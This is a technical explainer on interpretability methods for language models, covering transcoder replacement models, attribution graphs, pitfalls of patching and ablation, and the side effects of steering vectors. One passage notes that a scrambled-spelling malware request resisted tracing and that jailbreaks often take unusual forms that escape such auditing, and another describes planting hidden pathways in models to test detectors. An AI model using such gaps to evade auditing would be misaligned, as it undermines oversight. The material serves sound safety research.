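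### Running the replacement model on its own

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every feed-forward block's output with the transcoder's and let attention and normalisation run as usual. The result is a *replacement model* that computes with features throughout. Its errors compound from one layer to the next, as they do when SAEs are spliced into several layers.

The best replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts came from ordinary text, filtered to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens that almost any approximation would get right, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

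Agreement rates mean little unless we know which prompts they were measured on. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B on a narrow set of memory tasks. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on text written by a reasoning model, the base model from which it was fine-tuned already agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens without a transcoder.

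One might hope to stop the errors from compounding by training all the transcoders together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders to preserve the model's output under one condition and then tested them under another. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy loss in nats:

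| Training condition | Same condition at test | Different condition at test |
|---|---|---|
| All four blocks replaced, every encoder reads native activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 when errors pass to later layers |
| All four blocks replaced, errors pass to later layers | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 when encoders read native activations |
| One block replaced at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 when all four are replaced |

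The transcoders in the second row, which were trained with propagating errors, did well in the free-running model but badly on the native activations they were supposed to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each transcoder had learned to correct the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own block. A free-running replacement model can therefore match the original's output more closely by departing further from how the original computes it.

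Their own method splits the model's weight matrices into small pieces that add up to the originals, and keeps only the pieces that matter for a given input. Its loss rose by 0.32–0.42 nats under all three conditions. It does worse than the best transcoders under the conditions that favor transcoders, but it doesn't depend on a particular pattern of errors. However, an adversarial search over which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove could still ruin the output.

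Hu and colleagues made the task easier by keeping the base model's feed-forward blocks and training transcoders to supply only the difference that fine-tuning had made. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, these replacement models agreed with the original on 86–91% of tokens, with at most ten active features per token in each layer, and they stayed coherent over thousands of tokens. KL divergence also fell steadily as Hu and colleagues replaced fewer layers, which suggests that later transcoders did not depend on errors from earlier ones. However, this method leaves the base model's own computation unexplained.

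### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

To study how the original model handled a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations, attention weights and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each layer rescales its input).
2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks.
3. Use the saved attention weights and denominators as constants instead of computing them again.
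4. At every layer and token position, add the saved difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's.

Every activation and logit now matches the original. The software builds the local model from saved values after the native run, so it does not disturb that run. The stored errors, attention weights and denominators would be wrong on another prompt, so each prompt needs its own local model.

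Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the effect of one feature on the next linear. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. The researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the output logits. The weight of the edge from a source feature to a target is:

edge = (source's value) × (target's change per unit of source)

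The second factor adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold, apart from any constant offsets.

In the two-number network, the feature contributes 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.7 to the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. The error contributes 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. Together they give the native gap of 1, so 30% of the gap comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

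Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball". The graph had two main paths. Features for "plays" and "sport" raised the logits of several sports, while features for Michael Jordan raised the logit of basketball in particular and lowered that of football. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

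### The same output from a different mechanism

The local model's output matches by construction, so the match cannot show that the transcoder works in the same way as the block it replaces. Let M be the original block, T its transcoder and e(x) = M(x) − T(x) the error. If something changes the block's input from x to x + Δ, then:

- the original block gives M(x + Δ) = T(x + Δ) + e(x + Δ)
- the local model gives T(x + Δ) + e(x), because it keeps the old error

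When the input x changes by Δ, the responses of the transcoder and the original differ by e(x + Δ) − e(x), where e is the transcoder's error. The difference therefore depends on how quickly the error changes with the input, not on its size. A transcoder with a large constant error would respond exactly as the original does. One with no error on this prompt could still respond quite differently, because its error at x + Δ may not be zero.

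*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the extent to which a replacement computes its output by the same mechanism as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list using different steps. The paper's toy network takes the absolute value of each input separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, except that about 5% of the training data was one repeated point, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere.

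The transcoder learned a single feature for the repeated point because training rewards sparsity, and the general rule uses three active features there. This feature produces the right output on that point by the wrong mechanism. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network raises only its first output, while the memorised feature raises all three.

Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to also match the block's *Jacobian*, the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy network, though Olah presents the whole note as preliminary.

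Cross-layer transcoders may have a further problem because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a small network computing a Boolean function, they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. If the original network computes B from A and then C from B, a feature for A can write B and C directly, and the graph omits the step from B to C. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over many layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. It is unknown whether this reinforcement happens in the original model, so either graph could be misleading.

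### Perturbing both models

Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so Ameisen and colleagues measure it by perturbing the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. With attention frozen in both models, they change the activations at one token position, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a vector to the residual stream. They then subtract each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones and compare the differences layer by layer.

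One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With that cosine, even a perfectly scaled prediction would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the mismatch at this distance is in direction. The discrepancies compounded significantly over further layers, where the predicted change was far less accurate in size than in direction. Larger transcoders made worse errors in size. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the local model, unlike the original, does not rescale a growing disturbance.

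The graphs did better at ranking effects. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The graphs' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order.

Some apparent confirmations are close to automatic. As derived earlier, changing a feature adds a known vector to the residual stream. With attention frozen, that vector affects a later feature through nearly the same fixed weights that the researchers used to compute the edge. Knock-on effects are the informative cases. When inhibiting feature A weakens feature B, researchers can test whether feature C and the output then change as the graph predicts.

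In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model outputs "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant", the word that would come next. Removing these planning features made "an" less likely in such prompts, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed. The planning features therefore seem to act partly through intermediate features, which is consistent with the graphs.

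Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own case studies were a coarser check. They usually changed groups of features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. To change the output meaningfully, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of to zero. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, some of the rest may be in the error term, which an edit to the feature leaves in place.

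### What frozen attention and error nodes leave out

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but takes the head's attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because the token before "Sally" was also "Aunt".

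A more serious example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the text around option B, but not to the computation that identified 1945 as correct, which acted through the attention weights. The perturbation tests don't detect this omission because they freeze attention in both models. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

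Error nodes leave a different gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a behaviour back to one can go no further. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for auditors because transcoders reconstruct unusual text poorly and jailbreaks are often unusual text.

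Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through errors. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

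The second score falls faster because the explained fractions multiply along a path. If 80% of the input at every step is explained, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. Cross-layer graphs have shorter paths, which raises their replacement scores whether or not the original model uses equally short paths.

### Reconstruction and replacement come apart

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) separates two questions that earlier evaluations tended to merge. *Reconstruction* is how closely a transcoder matches each block's output. *Replacement* is how closely the whole free-running model matches the original's predictions, measured by KL divergence or next-token agreement. Despite its name, the replacement score falls under reconstruction, because it depends on the size of the error nodes.

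Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement, the original block's neurons with all but the most active set to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons did badly on both KL divergence and reconstruction error without a trained linear map after each block. With the map, they had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher reconstruction error. Adding more trained parts reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

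The comparison is somewhat uneven because the linear maps, unlike most of the published transcoders, were trained partly on KL. The four-layer experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues is also a reason not to treat low KL as proof of a shared mechanism.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the mechanism more directly by comparing Jacobians. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original block's. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The neuron-like features were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained from a different random seed. Olah expects even a good transcoder to score below 1 when neurons take part in several features at once, which makes the 0.3 less concerning, but the gap between the two groups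 of features is harder to explain.

Neurons can also be the nodes of an attribution graph. *ADAG* (2026) uses a neuron-based replacement model that leaves the forward pass unchanged on the given input. A graph that keeps every neuron has no reconstruction error to correct, but it has far more nodes to interpret, and any pruning leaves an unexplained remainder.

### Local replacement models for image generators

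Several groups have rebuilt the method for open language models, according to an overview on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies it to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several steps. Text and image tokens pass through separate feed-forward blocks but share attention layers. Mazur and colleagues trained separate transcoders for the text and image streams in each block, with the current step as an extra input.

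Their local model makes the same substitutions as the language version, with frozen attention weights, frozen normalisation denominators and a stored error for each transcoder. They also store a small correction for each attention layer, because recomputing attention from saved weights gives slightly different rounding. Without this correction, the local model's computed values would differ slightly from the original's, even though the two are algebraically equal.

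The resulting graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole image. Building it takes up to about 40 minutes on an H100 processor. To test a graph, Mazur and colleagues changed the features in it and generated the image again. In ten experiments, annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which was which. With the same number of features changed, those from the graph corrected a colour bias more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time.

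## How patching and ablation create states the network never reaches

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers usually have to change the activation and watch the output. The result is good evidence about the unmodified run only if the intervention changed what the researcher meant to change and nothing else. Interventions often fail to meet this condition because they create an *off-distribution activation*, one that no natural input would produce, which can make later layers behave in ways they otherwise never would.

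### What takes the component's place

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Later layers still need some input, so researchers have to choose a replacement:

- *zero ablation* uses zeros
- *mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over many inputs
- *resample ablation* uses its activation on another input, picked at random

Activation patching also takes the replacement from another input, but the researcher chooses that input because it differs from the original in a particular way, as Cirillo and colleagues did with the vacuum cleaner recording.

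The replacement value used in an ablation can create the effect that the ablation is supposed to measure. Suppose a network stores the answer to a yes-or-no question as (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false. Zero ablation gives (0, 0), which is neither. Erramilli did this to a small transformer compiled from a known program. Its output had been perfectly predictable (an R² of 1), but after the ablation R² fell to −0.51, worse than always guessing the average. The output weights had never received (0, 0) before, so the drop doesn't mean that the two numbers had been harmful.

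If both answers were equally common, mean ablation would give (0.5, 0.5), which is just as unnatural. Resampling always gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), but the rest of the network still holds information about the original input, so the combination may be new.

### Mixing two natural states

Researchers often want to replace only part of an activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the part that holds a particular variable, such as which of two names came first. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write its intervention as:

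ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_target + D A h_source]

The matrix A rewrites an activation in new coordinates. D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, I − D keeps the others, and A⁻¹ converts the combined result back to the original coordinates. Training adjusts A, with the model frozen, until swapping the variable's coordinates changes the model's output as if the variable had changed. The share of swaps that produce the intended output is the *interchange accuracy*. If A is the identity matrix, the method swaps chosen neurons.

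Swapping in an activation from another input can create a combination that no natural input produces. In the two-number network, suppose that on natural inputs the first number is always one larger than the second, as in (2, 1) and (5, 4), so the probability of "yes" is always 0.731. Copying the first number from (5, 4) into (2, 1) gives (5, 1), and the probability rises to 0.982. A researcher might conclude that the network uses the first number to decide between "yes" and "no", although its answer is the same on every natural input.

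Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. For example, suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take a source c + (r, 0) and a target c + (0, r), both on the edge. Combining the source's first coordinate with the target's second gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. If the activations were spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps would land outside it.

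Boxes aligned with the coordinates are the only convex regions where swapping a coordinate's value between two points never produces a point outside the region. Swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of the region's coordinate values, so a region that contains the result of every swap must contain all of those combinations.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in language models for three methods: mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two conditions' average activations), SAE reconstruction and DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They point out that this doesn't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are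 wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Many claims still hold despite a divergence if it doesn't affect the later computation. If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing downstream. Moving from (2, 1) to (5, 4) in the two-number network is one such change. It would still mislead someone studying how much each number contributes separately.

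Grant and colleagues give another harmless case, in which later layers use only the sign of a variable. If the variable is normally 3 on one kind of input and 1 on another, swapping the values may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the behaviour stays the same because both are positive.

*Pernicious* divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which three units read a four-number activation:

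- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the units sum to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activations switches both to A:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
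| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

One of the two switches happens entirely through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. The patch succeeds both times, but its success gives no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

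The damage can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score depends on unit 3 and a signal from the context. Natural activations lead to class C only if the signal exceeds 1.25, but when the patch switches on unit 3, a signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests the patch only in contexts where the signal is below 0.75 would not notice this change.

Whether a divergence is pernicious depends on what the researcher is claiming. The patch above shows that adding the vector switches the class, and that may be all that someone who wants to control the network needs to know.

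### The dispute over patching a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that DAS can find a direction that the network doesn't use. Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

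Suppose we now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the runs came from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and the patch wrote it into the second number, which is normally zero. The result misleadingly suggests that the direction carries x.

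Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and stop just before the name of the person John gives something to ("Mary"). They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names, both in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

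| Patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that the next weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the feed-forward direction that cannot influence the block's output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole block has a slight opposite effect. A direction can easily have such a part, because the block's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768 and so ignores at least three-quarters of them. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests.

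Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because natural activations usually vary partly along directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction may include some of them. They apply the test in the table's last row to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries x. Patching it in full changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

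However, this calculation uses the vector at its reduced length. Patching along the whole line through that vector, as Makelov and colleagues describe, gives an output of 5, and the third number passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because a network with a single output depends on its activations along only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

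Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patches in the feed-forward block had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. The original paper had argued that a low interchange accuracy is compatible with a real effect, because several components usually share a task and three patches of this strength would flip the answer.

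Makelov et al. and Wu et al. mostly agree on the algebra but disagree about what a successful patch means. The results from the whole-block patch and the random weights seem to favor Makelov et al. on whether this block normally carries the order of the names. But Wu et al. are right that a direction is not suspect just because part of it has no effect downstream.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

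In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so none of those prompts activates it. After an intervention, they switch the pathways off and check whether the answer flips back. If it does, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

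The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she". Three kinds of pathway show up as unusual activity in individual neurons. A fourth, the *in-range* kind, spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combined activity is unnatural.

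The table shows how well several detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, and the ranges cover all models and tasks.

| Detector | Visible in single neurons | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
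| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger change.

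Liu and Chen developed the clamping detectors themselves. These detectors rerun the intervention while holding every later feed-forward neuron within its range on natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. Some of the high scores are nearly guaranteed, because clamping a normally silent unit switches it off, and Liu and Chen define the correct label in almost the same way. In-range pathways are a fairer test. The projected version first moves the later activations toward similar natural ones. This helps on most of the larger models, but the detector still performs at chance on Qwen's pronoun task.

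The benchmark also supports the worry that DAS tends to select hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways of the three visible kinds. The share was at most 7% on the "is" or "are" task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. High interchange accuracy is therefore poor evidence that DAS has found the natural mechanism when an easier pathway exists.

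Liu and Chen then looked for the same signs in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. They also forced DAS to avoid the direction it had first found and the site's main directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, the check flagged none of the 2,232 successes under this restriction, which fits the view of Wu and colleagues that real signals spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task when the restriction was mild. The flagged cases are only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The check also caught at most 2.6% of in-range cases in the planted models.

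### Staying close to natural activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation h lies from the natural average μ, relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the natural activations. If the activations typically vary by 2 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 along the wide direction and 10 along the narrow one.

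*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds this check into a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, and labels them harmless if the patch had a small effect and pernicious if it had a large one. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation. Either label can be wrong, because a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect, and a small effect in one context may become large in another. The check also misses hidden pathways that a patched activation can trigger while staying close to natural ones.

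Another approach is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each mixture toward the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and made the learned directions transfer better to new classes.

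But an average of natural activations isn't necessarily natural. In the three-unit network above, the two class A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This average leaves all three units at zero, so the network assigns it to class B.

Liu and Chen penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty seems to help only when DAS can use the genuine signal. When they blocked DAS from using it, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

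### Later layers compensate

Even a perfectly natural replacement can give a misleading result if later layers make up for the missing part. In GPT-2 small, *name mover* heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and *backup* heads can do the same job. Erramilli replaced their outputs with averages and measured the fall in the logit gap between the right and wrong name:

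| Removed | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.463 |
| Eight backups | 0.350 |
| Both groups, if the effects simply added | 0.813 |
| Both groups, measured | 1.869 |

Each group looks fairly unimportant because the other still works. Removing a component therefore measures how well the network performs without it, which may be very different from how much the component normally contributes.

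Ablating some heads can also shrink the measured effect of others. *Negative name movers* suppress names that other heads have copied. Removing them raised the gap by 2.270 across eight sentence patterns, but by only 0.440 once the name movers were gone, because there was much less to suppress. Liu and Chen acknowledge that compensation also affects the clamping detectors, since later layers may react to the clamp.

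### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Patching can run in two directions. *Noising* puts a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and *denoising* puts its clean activation into a corrupted run. Suppose an output is 1 if both the component and the rest of the network have clean information, and 0 otherwise. Noising the component lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising it changes nothing. If the output is instead 1 when either of them has clean information, noising has no effect and denoising raises the output from 0 to 1.

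Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results the *interaction*:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The difference between a component's noising and denoising effects is provably at most the change in the component times the change in everything that bypasses it, times the maximum curvature of the later computation. The difference is therefore small when the prompts differ by one word. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, with a corrupted prompt that used three different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

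Neither ranking is entirely right. The name mover with the largest denoising effect, 2.575, had a noising effect of only 0.294, which placed it twelfth. Noising ranked all nine heads that help detect the repeated name among the top 26 of 144, while denoising ranked only one of them that high. Restoring those heads in a prompt with no repeated name gives the rest of the network little it can use.

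Adding up single-head effects can also give a badly wrong total. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit gap by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed.

Testing every combination is impossible, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs alone. Erramilli suggests starting with additive effects and adding interactions only if the additive predictions fail on held-out interventions. On the name task, adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised R² on held-out interventions from 0.752 to 0.887. In a test of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, additive effects alone reached an R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it.

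## Steering vectors and their side effects

Researchers can compute a steering vector once and add it to any later run, whereas a patch needs a second run to supply its replacement. Developers use steering vectors to change how a model behaves, and researchers also use them to argue that a direction in activation space encodes a concept. Most steering vectors change many behaviours besides the intended one, which is a problem for both developers and the researchers' argument.

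### Building and adding a vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, give a model the same multiple-choice question twice. One copy ends with the answer letter that expresses a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other ends with the opposite answer. They save the activation h at the answer letter each time and average the differences over N questions:

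v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, trait answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Most of what the two copies share cancels in the subtraction. To steer, the software adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Developers often add the vector at every token position.

In the two-number network, suppose the activations average (3, 1) when the trait is present and (2, 1.5) when it is absent. The steering vector is the difference, (1, −0.5). Adding it to (2, 1) gives (3, 0.5), which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.731 to 0.924.

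The same vector can also change other quantities that later layers compute from those two numbers. If a second behaviour depends on their sum, that sum rises from 3 to 3.5. In general, a quantity that later layers compute as a weighted sum, with weights r, changes by α(v · r), which is zero only if v and r are perpendicular.

### Control and evidence

A developer who wants shorter answers can add a vector and count the words, without needing to know why the answers became shorter. A researcher who claims that the vector is the model's representation of brevity has to rule out other explanations, for example, that the vector shortens answers by making the model less thorough or less willing to take initiative. If a vector changes thirty behaviours, the fact that it changes one of them is weak evidence that it encodes that one in particular. Adding a vector at high strength can also create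 an off-distribution activation, in which case the vector may work through a pathway that natural inputs never use.

An edit can also make a model output a word without making it reason with the concept. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited concepts inside Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of a KV cache. In one kind of task, the model had to identify a country and then give a fact about it, such as its language. Changing the country from Brazil to Mexico should have changed the answer to Spanish, but in such tasks the edited models often output the new concept itself, such as "Mexico".

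### Sixty-seven behaviours

Most steering studies check only a few side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others, in three models. The behaviours included conciseness, empathy, initiative and strictness in refusing requests. For each one, they:

1. built a difference-of-means vector and chose a fixed layer near the middle of the model
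2. found the widest range of strengths that did not produce degenerate text
3. generated four answers at each of five strengths for 96 prompts, which ranged from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests
4. had a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4

This took about 128,000 generations per model. Ong and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's score against steering strength. They report a side effect as the total change in score across the range of strengths, and count it only if it remains statistically significant after correcting for the thousands of pairs tested.

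| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that their own vector reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Some vectors were much more selective than others. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9. Steering towards clearer explanations of policy had the largest side effect on that model, raising initiative by 1.09 points.

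Ong and colleagues also added random directions, to test whether any sufficiently large push would disturb the model this much. These moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The side effects therefore seem to depend on the particular directions, although this control covered just six cells and one random seed. The main measurements have stronger support, because when Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half and analyzed each half separately, the two rankings of side effects correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

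A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. It ranged from minimal answers to answers with more initiative, examples and explanation. Many vectors with different names therefore partly do the same thing by making the model elaborate more or less, which is a good reason not to treat a vector's name as a description of what it encodes. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern isn't simply a result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores. About half of the significant side effects remained largely intact after the researchers removed the pattern.

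All of these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a correlation of 0.93 on the answers it rescored. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement between the researcher and the judge met the planned standard for only four.

### Why cosine similarity misses side effects

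Developers sometimes check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for vector A's effect on behaviour B as for vector B's effect on behaviour A. In the three models, Ong and colleagues found 39, 95 and 53 pairs for which these effects had opposite signs, or 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of the opposite-sign pairs held up in a stricter retest.

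This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction in which later layers detect it. Suppose two behaviours depend on the same pair of numbers:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | First number minus second |
| B | (1, 2) | First number plus second |

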